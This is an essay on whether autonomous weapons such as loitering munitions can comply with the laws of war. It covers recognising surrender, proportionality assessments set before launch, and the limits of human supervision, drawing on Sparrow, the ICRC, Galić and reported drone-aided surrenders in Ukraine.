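Suppose a weapon may attack people along 200 metres of trench for five minutes, which are very tight limits. A soldier there stops firing and raises his hands. Perhaps four seconds have passed, and his body gives off the same heat. He is also in the same place, so any geofence that allowed an attack on him while he was firing would still allow one as he surrenders.

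A shorter time window reduces the chance that someone will surrender while the weapon is active, but the benefit is limited because soldiers often surrender in response to an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tank crew has a 1 per cent chance of surrendering in any half-hour for reasons unconnected with the loitering munition, and a 2 per cent chance of surrendering because they hear it coming. Cutting the window from 30 minutes to 5 reduces the first chance to about 0.17 per cent but leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls only from about 3 to 2.2 per cent.

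A target class can exclude surrendering soldiers slightly more reliably if its profile includes something they give up. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a weapon might identify enemy troops as body-sized heat sources within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who threw his rifle well away would then drop out of the class. But one who raised his hands with the rifle still slung on his back would stay in it, as would one who had collapsed on top of his rifle.

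Sensors that track posture would still leave some cases unclear. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a weapon and raising his hands may produce much the same readings as one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. It also notes that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. A warm body lying still may be a soldier who is unconscious, asleep or waiting in ambush, and of these Article 41 protects only the unconscious soldier.

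### Sparrow's argument and the technical fixes

Sparrow wrote about ethics rather than law. He grants that a weapon may reliably tell a tank from a car, but argues that it would still have to perceive what people are doing, which is harder than perceiving what they are. In 2015 he expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved much since then, so this part of his argument is now weaker.

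His argument about context has held up better over time. He thinks recognising surrender means recognising intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, to have the enemy notice, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy not to notice. The gestures that convey these intentions vary between countries and kinds of unit.

Some soldiers also pretend to surrender to gain an advantage, which the law forbids as perfidy. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, troops could raise them whenever it was overhead and start fighting again once it left. If its designers made it require stronger evidence of surrender, it would kill more people whose surrender was genuine. A human attacker faces the same dilemma, but may know what this enemy unit did yesterday and can send someone to take prisoners.

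Sparrow adds that soldiers who surrender to a machine with no troops nearby might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time, because nobody has taken them prisoner. Attackers who knew this might come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

He leaves open how reliable a weapon would have to be. It might have to match soldiers' actual record, including their carelessness, or a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, or be almost perfect. The first standard suits people who care most about reducing the total harm of war. Article 41 fits the second standard best, because it covers anyone whom the attacker "should" recognise as hors de combat.

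Several proposals would avoid the problem instead of solving it. Sparrow credits some of them to John Canning, an American who was among the early writers on armed robots, and finds that each has a drawback.

| Proposal | How it would help | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every strike | The person can look for signs of surrender | It needs a radio link and enough time, and the weapon is no longer autonomous |
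| The weapon attacks only forces that are firing | Anyone still firing has not surrendered | Troops can lawfully stop firing until the weapon leaves |
| The weapon attacks only uncrewed systems | Nobody aboard can surrender | This rules out most of its military uses |
| The weapon is non-lethal, or aims only at the enemy's guns | Fewer surrendering soldiers die | Rubber bullets and gas can kill, and so can a hit on a tank's gun |
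| Every unit carries a surrender beacon | A radio signal is easy for a machine to read | Many fighters would have no beacon, or a broken one |
| Armies use the weapon only in certain kinds of warfare | Surrender is rare or easy to recognise there | This excludes much of the fighting on land |

Sparrow thinks that armies could plausibly fit surrender beacons to aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but not to every infantry unit, and certainly not to every insurgent group. Weapons would still need to recognise other signals of surrender unless states agreed that soldiers without an active beacon had not surrendered. Under that agreement, a soldier with his hands up would be a lawful target if his beacon's battery was flat. A beacon also can't show that a surrender is sincere, since a soldier could feign one by pressing a button.

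Sparrow prefers to confine these weapons to certain kinds of warfare. Warfare against submerged submarines is a good example, because they usually surrender by surfacing or using an underwater telephone. He also thinks the person who launches a weapon can sometimes recognise surrender or wounds. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if it reaches its target quickly and chooses among a few targets that its user is watching at launch. It is on a "long leash" if it searches for a long time or picks targets that nobody has singled out.

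He illustrates the tight leash with the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo, which may run for as long as forty minutes at its maximum range. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. The loitering munition's half-hour is shorter, but a time limit alone does not put it on a tight leash, because its user is not watching any particular tank when it takes off.

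Sparrow remains undecided whether a commander may use a weapon on a long leash. Perhaps a commander may accept the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered if that risk is low enough. But the duty to take precautions might be owed to each person whose life is at risk, and a low average risk would not satisfy that duty.

### Soldiers who have surrendered to drones and robots

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines, but people were operating the machines in the cases on record.

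The earliest reported surrender to a drone dates from February 1991. The battleship USS Missouri had been shelling Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, using a Pioneer drone to spot where its rounds fell. USS Wisconsin then flew its own Pioneer low over the island. According to *Pioneer plots a course to the Smithsonian*, from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, the Iraqis heard the engine, expected more shells, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. We Are The Mighty's *This was the first time in history that humans surrendered* reports that the drone's operator referred the matter to the ship's commanding officer. US ground troops later captured the men, according to the National Air and Space Museum.

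The story is disputed, and the book *Unmanned* calls it "completely debunked", so it is weak evidence. Even in the Navy's version, the drone only supplied the pictures, and people interpreted the waving cloth as surrender.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme has a procedure for surrendering to a drone. A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place by telephone or chatbot, then raises both hands and keeps the drone in sight. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then uses it to lead him to Ukrainian troops. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners, and conclude that the Russian has surrendered once he follows the drone. The procedure removes most of the ambiguity about whether he is surrendering, because both sides know the signal in advance and a person checks it.

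In February 2025 Ukrainian paratroopers used a drone with a loudspeaker to warn Russian soldiers of a coming night attack and offer them the chance to surrender. Nine accepted and followed the drone to Ukrainian positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025).

That summer a Ukrainian brigade attacked a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. As a robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that the Ukrainians saw the message through a drone, and that drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. An autonomous weapon designed to detect raised hands might have missed this surrender.

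More than 100 Russians surrendered with the help of drone units in the winter of 2025–26, according to *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In one case, the operators spotted signs in the windows of a house asking to be taken prisoner. They passed on instructions, and Ukrainian soldiers later detained the man inside. In another, four men followed directions from a drone's loudspeaker out of a dugout while their own side tried to kill them. An armed ground robot took three more prisoners in late January, but a Ukrainian brigade was operating it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter*.

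Surrenders sometimes depended largely on people on the ground. In February 2026 Ukrainian forces used a loudspeaker drone to warn a group of Russians that they had one hour before their shelter would be destroyed. Two soldiers who had already surrendered persuaded three others to join them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian command opens fire as five soldiers surrender to Ukraine*.

The largest claim dates from autumn 2026, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 men in an offensive that relied heavily on drones and ground robots (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Operators controlled the robots from command centres far behind the front. The Ukrainian video, which CNN could not verify, shows human captors guarding the prisoners and making them call a roll.

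Almost all the Ukrainian accounts come from one side, which has a reason to publicise its successes. They don't show how often an operator missed or ignored an attempt to surrender. But they support Sparrow's point about context. The signals included window signs and a handwritten message, and operators often had to explain what to do next, wait for an answer and arrange for someone to take the prisoners in.

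### Does an attacker have to make surrender possible?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can correctly reply that an attacker has no general duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender. Soldiers may ambush an enemy column without warning, however hopeless its position. Article 42 of the Protocol makes an exception for people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Once they land in enemy territory, the attacker must give them a chance to surrender unless they are clearly committing a hostile act.

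This reply covers soldiers who never tried to surrender, but not those who tried to without an invitation. Killing a soldier by surprise may break no rule, but killing one whose hands have been up for five minutes may well do so. The result depends on whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender. The duty to take feasible precautions limits the excuse that nobody was in a position to see the gesture. Without that limit, attackers could escape Article 41 by not looking. The excuse is weak if the commander had a reconnaissance drone free to watch the trench, and much stronger if the enemy was jamming all the commander's radio links.

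If an autonomous weapon has no link to its user, an enemy has nobody to surrender to. Some also reply that missiles and artillery shells can't accept a surrender either, but the people who fire them can stop firing. If the Faylaka story is true, the battleship's guns were over the horizon, but the Iraqis survived because people were watching the island through a drone and could pass on what they saw.

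Some lawyers have held that ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them into custody. In the Iraq War, the crew of an American Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after a military lawyer advised that they were still valid targets. Like most authorities, Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte reject this strict view. They think that whether troops can surrender to an aircraft depends on the circumstances. An army that applied the strict view to autonomous weapons would not need them to recognise surrender. But Sparrow thinks that the ban on denying quarter would then rule out using such weapons on a long leash.

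The best reply is that armies can restrict these weapons to objects such as incoming missiles and uncrewed boats, which cannot surrender. The reply is weaker for objects with people inside.

A tank crew inside the loitering munition's permitted area might decide to surrender after seeing the rest of their company destroyed. They would stop, turn the turret to face backwards, open the hatches and climb on to the hull with their hands raised, which is roughly how Sparrow says tank crews usually surrender. The tank would still pass all of the munition's tests, so the munition would attack it.

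A working tank can still be a military objective, and the proportionality rule in Article 51 mentions only civilians, although some lawyers extend it to soldiers who have surrendered. But the crew are standing on the tank, so nobody who could see them could attack it without attacking them, even if a lawyer for the attackers argued that only the tank was the target. The attackers would also gain little by destroying the tank, because they can expect to capture it intact.

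Restricting targets to objects still makes the problem smaller. A crew takes longer to surrender than a soldier who only has to raise his hands, and the steps are easier to see. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn to recognise them. But a designer would have to add that ability, because a profile of shape and heat does not include it. A simple rule to spare any tank whose turret faced backwards would not work, since enemy crews could drive around that way to avoid attack.

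Wounds are harder to detect in a vehicle than in the open. From outside, a tank whose crew are unconscious may look like one whose crew are waiting to fire. A human gunner could not tell the difference either, so striking the tank would probably not breach Article 41, even though the crew were defenceless.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's status can change quickly. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using them would not carry a significant risk of violations.

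The judgement is harder still when civilians may be taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever his purpose. But he is still protected if he means to sell the weapons for his own profit, and is a lawful target only while he is helping the enemy.

The ICRC also warns that using such weapons in swarms, or in large numbers generally, might amount to denying quarter. Suppose an army sends 40 munitions against a platoon of 30 soldiers, and each munition kills one person who matches the profile. After ten strikes, the 20 survivors raise their hands. If the munitions cannot recognise the surrender, the remaining 30 are enough to kill all 20 survivors.

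A limit on the number of strikes helps here. If the army had sent only 15 munitions, 15 soldiers would have survived, but five of the dead would still have been men with their hands up.

Nobody in this example ordered that there be no survivors, and the commander may even have hoped that some soldiers would surrender. Whether the attack breaches Article 40 depends on whether the ban forbids only the deliberate denial of any chance to surrender or also requires attackers to keep that chance open, a question Sparrow raises but does not answer. The ICRC says only that the use of such weapons "may" violate the ban, depending on the circumstances. Its case is stronger if the commander knew that the weapons could not recognise surrender and sent enough of them to kill everyone, because the result was then foreseeable.

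The record from Ukraine supports the ICRC on the main point. An army would most want to use an autonomous weapon against people in places where enemy soldiers are dug in and no civilians are left. In such places, cornered soldiers have held up signs and come out of their dugouts to surrender. Even with no civilians in the area, it would not have been safe to assume that everyone there was still fighting.

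But the ban is broader than the argument from surrender requires. It would also rule out a weapon that shot back only at someone who was firing, within a second of the shot, though such a weapon would rarely hit a person who had surrendered. To justify banning that weapon, the ICRC has to rely on its other reasons, including the danger to civilians and its ethical objection to letting a machine's sensors trigger the killing of a person.

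## Can proportionality be settled in advance for every possible strike?

Even if a weapon attacks only working enemy tanks whose crews are still fighting, a strike can be unlawful because of the civilians nearby. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to compare the two before launch. In some areas the user can do this with a fairly simple method, but only if they already know the area well.

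### Forecasting harm and advantage

The proportionality rule concerns what an attacker expects, so a bad result does not by itself prove a violation. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians. If it unpredictably kills 15, the attacker has not broken the rule, provided that five deaths would not have been excessive. An attacker who launches a strike expecting excessive civilian deaths does break the rule, even if the civilians have all left by the time it lands.

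Expected harm depends on who is near the target at the moment of the strike, and it includes indirect harm from damage to services. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a discussion of the rule by about 20 military, government and academic experts in Quebec in June 2016. In one scenario, an attack on a power plant cuts off a hospital's electricity. One expert imagined a commander who knows the hospital has generators and a week's fuel, but not whether more fuel will arrive. The commander can foresee some harm to patients but can hardly say how much. The expert thought the commander must still take that harm into account.

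Experience makes indirect harm easier to foresee. One participant pointed out that after the power cuts of the 1990–91 Gulf War, attackers could no longer call such effects hypothetical. In 2003 the US-led coalition in Iraq attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations are easier to repair. But most of the experts rejected the idea that an attacker may count on later repairs when judging whether the harm is excessive.

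The same problem could arise with the loitering munition. The tank it hits might be beside an electricity substation that supplies a clinic ten kilometres outside the geofence. A camera might detect the substation, but only someone familiar with the local grid would know that it supplies the clinic.

Military advantage varies just as much. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing effectively on friendly troops. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. The experts in Quebec agreed that an attacker can therefore lawfully cause more civilian deaths in destroying one tank than in destroying an identical one, even though nearly all of them thought every civilian life counts the same.

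Most of the experts also said that the expected advantage depends on the chance of obtaining it. A 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the expected advantage of attacking it, but by less than if the attacker were sure. A very large advantage that is extremely unlikely may not count at all. Purely political gains do not count, and neither does the hope that power cuts will lower civilian morale.

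### One strike or the attack as a whole

Some strikes achieve little on their own but contribute to a larger plan. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps around the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect the invasion there. With cases like this in mind, ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of "the attack as a whole" and not only of its separate parts.

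No treaty specifies how large the whole may be. One legal writer would include the entire military campaign, but the experts in Quebec thought the whole must be an operation with defined limits. Some of them warned against counting victory as the advantage, because victory would seem to outweigh any amount of civilian harm.

According to the ICRC, how the user of an autonomous weapon must assess military advantage depends on how the strikes are related. For example, if an army launches loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a complex attack on an air-defence system, the user may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the attack on the whole system. If the strikes are not related in this way, the user must weigh the advantage of each one separately. If a munition hunts for any tank in a set area, unconnected with a wider operation, the user can count only the advantage of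 destroying that tank.

This approach could allow too many civilian deaths if users counted the same advantage more than once. Suppose, hypothetically, that an air-defence system has eight radars and that a reasonable commander would accept up to eight civilian deaths to disable the whole system. If users weighed the deaths from each radar strike against the full value of disabling the system, they could accept eight deaths per strike, or 64 in all. They should therefore count only what each strike itself contributes.

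That contribution also depends on whether the other strikes succeed. If aircraft can fly through safely only when all eight radars are gone, and each munition has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its radar, the chance of destroying all eight is about 17 per cent, so the user cannot treat a safe route as a certain gain.

### A worst-case assessment

The ICRC says that users must ensure that every possible strike is proportionate, but it does not prescribe a way of checking. The best method is probably a worst-case assessment:

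1. Find the greatest civilian harm that any permitted strike could be expected to cause.
2. Find the least military advantage that any permitted strike could be expected to bring.
3. Ask whether that harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage.

If it would not be, every permitted strike passes. Write S for the set of strikes that the limits permit, H(s) for the expected harm from strike s, and A(s) for its anticipated advantage. Then for every s in S:

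H(s) ≤ H_max and A(s) ≥ A_min.

No strike causes more expected harm than H_max or brings less advantage than A_min. Reducing the harm or increasing the advantage cannot make an acceptable strike excessive, so if H_max is acceptable for A_min, the user has settled proportionality for every strike.

The method replaces separate judgements about the 60,000 combinations of place and minute in the munition's box with a single judgement. The user has to rank the harms and the advantages separately, then compare one harm with one advantage. This doesn't require a rate of exchange between lives and tanks. Harms can be hard to rank, because one strike might kill a farmer while another cuts off a clinic's power. The user can then imagine a strike that does both, which overstates the harm but makes the judgement more cautious.

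"Greatest harm" here means the most harm a reasonable user would expect at any permitted place and time. A standard based on the worst imaginable accident would rule out nearly every attack. In the earlier model of a quiet day, with the box empty at launch, the expected number of people within 100 metres of a strike half an hour later is only about 0.0003.

The table applies the method to the loitering munition in several versions of its box. The figures for deaths are invented.

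| What the limits permit | Greatest expected harm | Least advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on working tanks in empty fields | Almost none | One working tank | Passes |
| The same, but with a village in one corner | 20 deaths | One working tank | Fails, unless the tank is exceptionally important |
| The same, with the village cut out of the geofence | Almost none | One working tank | Passes |
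| Strikes in fields that contain an occupied farmhouse and an abandoned tank | One death | Almost none | Fails |
| The same, but only on moving vehicles | One death | One working tank | Depends on the state of the battle |

A user who excludes the village from the box also has to exclude a margin around it. If the village fills a square kilometre in the corner of the box and fragments are dangerous up to 200 metres away, the user has to exclude about 1.4 square kilometres, or 7 per cent of the box. The munition then cannot attack a tank that drives into the village, however valuable the target.

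The abandoned tank causes a different problem. If it is beyond repair, it is usually no longer a military objective. But if the enemy might repair it in a month or two, destroying it could still bring a small advantage. The method then compares that advantage with the death at the farmhouse, even if the tank is three kilometres from the house.

A failed assessment therefore does not prove that any of the possible strikes would be unlawful. If the user's estimates are right, no plan that passes allows a disproportionate strike, but a harmless plan can fail. A user who knows exactly where the abandoned tank is can divide the box into zones and assess each zone separately. If nobody is near the abandoned tank, and only working tanks could be near the farmhouse, both zones may pass.

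Requiring the target to be moving is a cruder fix, because it excludes every working tank that has stopped as well as the abandoned one. It would also fail if the enemy started towing the abandoned tank away. The farmhouse would still be at risk, so the user would still have to decide whether destroying a working tank justifies an expected death.

All these repairs depend on human knowledge of the place. Someone has to know that people still live in the village and that yesterday's fighting left an abandoned tank in the fields. The software can then keep the munition away from both, but it can't detect that the user has overlooked one of them. A user who doesn't know about the tank will set A_min too high and approve the launch, even if the arithmetic is correct.

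A more basic difficulty, Sari argues, is that a proportionality assessment presupposes a verified target, so if nobody can finish verifying an unknown target at activation, nobody can carry out the assessment then either. A user can partly avoid this by making a conditional judgement that if the munition hits a working enemy tank anywhere in these fields, the civilian harm will not be excessive. This conclusion is useful to reach before launch, but it does not establish that the munition will hit such a tank.

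### Damage estimates and preset thresholds

Armed forces already have methods for estimating how many civilians an attack will kill. Schmitt and Thurnher describe one that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of, and how likely civilians are to be inside them. The estimate determines who may approve the attack. For example, a battalion commander might approve attacks expected to kill no civilians, while only a general could approve one expected to kill three.

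These approval levels are policy, and an attack is not lawful just because its estimated harm falls below the threshold. The person with authority to approve it still has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. In unplanned attacks, this person is often the pilot or the commander of the troops on the ground.

Schmitt and Thurnher think that an autonomous weapon could certainly estimate civilian harm in this way, because the method uses objective data and algorithms. They expect military advantage to be harder for a machine to judge. They therefore suggest that a person should decide beforehand how much civilian harm would be acceptable for each kind of target and load that number into the weapon. If h(z) is the weapon's estimate of civilian deaths from its sensor readings and X is the permitted maximum for a tank, the weapon has to pass one more test before it may strike:

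h(z) ≤ X.

They suggest that one civilian would generally be a reasonable value of X for an enemy tank in a high-intensity war. A weapon whose threshold nobody can change would need a very cautious value. If the fighting had died down so much that destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would not use that weapon.

A user could set an adjustable threshold for the current situation before launch, or change it by radio while the weapon was searching. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that weapons will eventually adjust the threshold themselves, within rules set by people. The threshold might allow more civilian harm if the weapon found a concentration of tanks, which is a greater threat than a single tank, or if it found a tank heading towards the front.

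This proposal relies much more on the weapon than a worst-case assessment does. In a worst-case assessment, a person who knows the area chooses limits that exclude every strike with excessive expected harm. With a threshold, the weapon has to estimate the harm when it finds a target. The loitering munition in the example could not do this, because none of its tests checks for bystanders. Even a weapon with a good camera might miss people indoors. If it detected only half the people present, a threshold of one could permit a strike that would kill two.

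The experts in Quebec saw a related danger in current methods, whose apparent scientific precision might lead an attacker to disregard harm that is hard to measure, such as the effect of a power cut on a hospital. An attacker who expects such harm has to consider it even without a reliable figure.

### Objections to fixing the judgement early

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called them "unlike quantities and values". An Israeli military manual likewise says there is no set formula for weighing them. Loading a value of one civilian per tank into a weapon records somebody's judgement as a number but doesn't show that the judgement was right.

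Lawyers disagree about whether the need for proportionality assessments makes autonomous weapons unlawful. In a 2015 debate on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, Sebastian Wuschka argued that using the weapons would be unlawful because they cannot be entrusted with these assessments. Rebecca Crootof agreed that machines could not yet make them, but replied that the commander can do so before deployment. Another contributor to the site suggested that software could give extra weight to objects such as schools when estimating damage, but accepted that nobody had found a way to quantify how to weigh that damage against military advantage. Crootof's answer is convincing for an area of empty fields, where the commander can see that no strike would cause excessive harm. It is less convincing for a town, where the commander would need to know much more about each strike.

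A more serious problem is that the military advantage of a strike can fall after launch. Suppose the loitering weapons are already searching for the eight radars when headquarters cancels the air raid. The radars are still military objectives and the civilians near them have not moved, but destroying a radar no longer helps any aircraft get through that day. A strike that was proportionate as part of the raid may now be excessive. Unless someone can still send the weapons new instructions, they will attack based on the earlier assessment.

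A worst-case assessment can allow for this if the user foresees it and sets A_min at the value of a radar without the raid. The launch might then fail the assessment. A short time window also helps.

Another danger is that people may treat thresholds as a licence. A threshold of one sets when the weapon must hold fire, but staff may come to read it as permission to kill one civilian for every tank. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm even when that harm would not be excessive. If the munition finds a parked tank with one farmer beside it and has 20 minutes of flight left, waiting might save his life, but the threshold would let the munition strike at once.

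Even under a low threshold, the permitted harm adds up over many launches. If a headquarters raised the threshold from one to two after a bad week, it would double the harm permitted in every later launch. An officer who approves strikes one at a time may also become careless, but has to decide on each strike separately.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that commanders already approve attacks in advance using estimates, and that pilots already drop bombs on coordinates someone else has programmed, sometimes without seeing the target. The experts in Quebec thought the main assessment should normally take place before troops reach the scene.

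This is a good reply to the objection that an advance judgement is unlawful in itself. But current practice often also includes a later check. A pilot who arrives and finds more civilians than expected has to reassess the attack. One expert in Quebec said that in his experience, forces had called off more attacks on unexpected targets than they had carried out. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that a final check of the scene can change many decisions.

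### The reasonable commander

Courts do not require a commander to have predicted the result of an attack correctly. The leading standard comes from *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges' test was whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of the information they had, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

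One incident in the case was the shelling of a football tournament in the Dobrinja district. About 200 people were there, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. Half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecution had asked them to assess the military advantage of each incident separately, and they did so for this one.

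This standard helps a user of an autonomous weapon who forecast carefully, but not one who had recent footage of the village and did not watch it.

Reasonable commanders can still disagree about whether a strike is proportionate. The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing thought many would agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate, but might disagree in close cases. Some of the experts in Quebec had heard different armed forces give radically different answers about the same hypothetical attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that where there is reason for hesitation, the interests of civilians should prevail. A user who follows that advice would choose limits under which even the worst permitted strike is clearly acceptable, instead of looking for the highest defensible number of civilian deaths.

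The Galić case concerned a general's criminal guilt, which is a separate question from whether an army complied with the law. Several of the experts said a party to a conflict can violate the rule even if no individual is guilty of a crime. An army might do so by giving an untrained lieutenant a weapon with a preset threshold and leaving him to decide where it was suitable.

The harm that an attacker can reasonably expect also changes with experience. One expert said that attackers should revise their forecasts when damage assessments show that earlier attacks had effects they did not predict, especially if there is a pattern. If the first ten munitions kill three farmers in fields that their users believed to be empty, the user of the eleventh can no longer reasonably expect almost no harm.

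## Can human supervision or better onboard recognition supply the missing judgement?

A forecast that was reasonable at launch can prove wrong while the munition is still searching. A person watching the attack could then call off the strike, or the weapon's software could recognise the problem and hold fire.

### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the strike would be disproportionate. Suspending it is often enough. For example, if a family is walking past a tank and the munition has 20 minutes of flight left, its user can make it circle until the family has gone.

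The provision doesn't say to whom the problem must become apparent. Read narrowly, it would never require a user who switches off the screen to stop an attack, but other duties rule out that reading. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, adds that they must update what they know if time passes between the decision to attack and the attack itself. In his view, an army doesn't have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

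Quéguiner also discusses "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave little time for checks. The munition's target is similar, because nobody planned an attack on that particular vehicle. For such targets, he accepts that attackers may use a faster analysis with preset criteria if it still allows practical precautions. But he cites a Human Rights Watch report on the 2003 war in Iraq, which found that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets but much less well for emerging ones, because there was too little time to make the estimates precise.

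### What a supervisor needs

To call off a strike, a supervisor needs a live picture of the target and its surroundings, enough time to react and a working link to the weapon. A supervised autonomous weapon strikes unless someone stops it, so if any of these is missing, the strike goes ahead. If each is independently in place for 80 per cent of bad strikes, the supervisor can stop only about half of them.

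| | Live picture | Time to react | Working link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The video freezes or breaks up | Repeated attempts to send the order use up seconds | The order to stop never arrives |
| Speed | The scene changes while the supervisor is looking at it | The supervisor has seconds, not minutes | Even a short delay matters |
| Many weapons per supervisor | Each video gets only a glance | Two weapons may need attention at once | More videos compete for the same radio capacity |

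The time a supervisor has to call off an attack depends on when the weapon shows them its target. A loitering munition diving at 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second, from a kilometre away would hit the tank after 20 seconds. If the video and the command each take a second to arrive, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a bystander and decide, 8 seconds remain for the munition to turn away. If the dive starts 500 metres from the tank, the order to turn away arrives two seconds after the explosion.

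A designer could have the munition show its target to the supervisor and circle for a minute before diving. Defina's article in Grounded Curiosity similarly suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at "human speed". The delay would matter little against a parked tank. A ship's gun must fire at an incoming missile too quickly to allow such a delay, so its supervisor can realistically only decide when to switch automatic mode on and off.

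Fighter pilots who supervise armed drones may also have too little time to check proposed targets. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot rushing through a list of targets proposed by a drone's AI might overlook a civilian aircraft that the AI had wrongly included.

### When the link fails

Jamming is a serious problem for supervision because it is also one of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon. An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by cutting its link, whereas an autonomous weapon can carry on. *GURU* (2026) reports that one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft in trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and that some of the trials took place with communications offline and GPS unavailable. This is evidence that aircraft can continue a mission without a link, but not that the commander can still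 supervise them, because a commander who cannot reach an aircraft cannot call off its attack.

Designers can make the link a condition of striking. The weapon would receive a short signal every few seconds and could attack only if the last one was recent. If c is the time of the last signal and k is the longest permitted gap, this adds a fifth test to the four that the weapon already applies:

t − c ≤ k.

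With k set at five seconds, a munition that lost contact would not fire unless the link returned before its time window closed. The enemy could therefore protect its tanks by jamming the signal. The test also shows only that the link is working, so the supervisor might be looking at another screen, or at a video that has frozen while the much smaller control signal still gets through.

The ICRC's fallback is for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. This limits how long the danger lasts, but it doesn't protect civilians who arrive while the weapon is still active, such as passengers on a bus that stops beside the tank in the twelfth minute of a 30-minute flight.

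### One supervisor, many weapons

Armies want one person to supervise many weapons, because otherwise autonomy does little to reduce the number of personnel needed. Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can handle, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can work without attention divided by the time its operator needs to deal with it. If each munition flies for 30 minutes and needs 20 seconds of attention when it finds a target, the fan-out is 90.

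That figure is far too high for supervising strikes, because munitions don't take turns to find targets. Suppose that each munition finds one target at a random moment in the half-hour. With n munitions, the chance that at least two of them need the supervisor at the same time is:

1 − (1 − (n − 1) × 20/1,800)ⁿ

The chance is about 20 per cent for five munitions, 65 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifteen. Yet fifteen munitions need only five minutes of attention in total, so the supervisor would have nothing to decide for most of the half-hour. Real targets also tend to come in groups. If fifteen munitions reach the same tank column together, most will strike without anyone having looked at the scene.

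Field trials have produced more encouraging results for other tasks. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied DARPA exercises at US Army urban training sites. The last exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander's workload, estimated partly from physiological sensors, often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. But completing a mission does not show that a commander would notice every civilian, and a few minutes of overload is long enough for several munitions to find targets and strike.

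Sudden changes in the number of drones can also affect a supervisor. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and viewers had to name its colour. They were less accurate when a clip contained eight more drones than the one before than when the number had stayed the same. Smaller changes had no clear effect on accuracy. The task was much simpler than judging a strike, but the result is a reason to be cautious about giving a supervisor a second group of munitions in mid-flight.

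### Do people correct the machine or follow it?

Even with a good picture and enough time, a supervisor may simply accept what the machine proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias.

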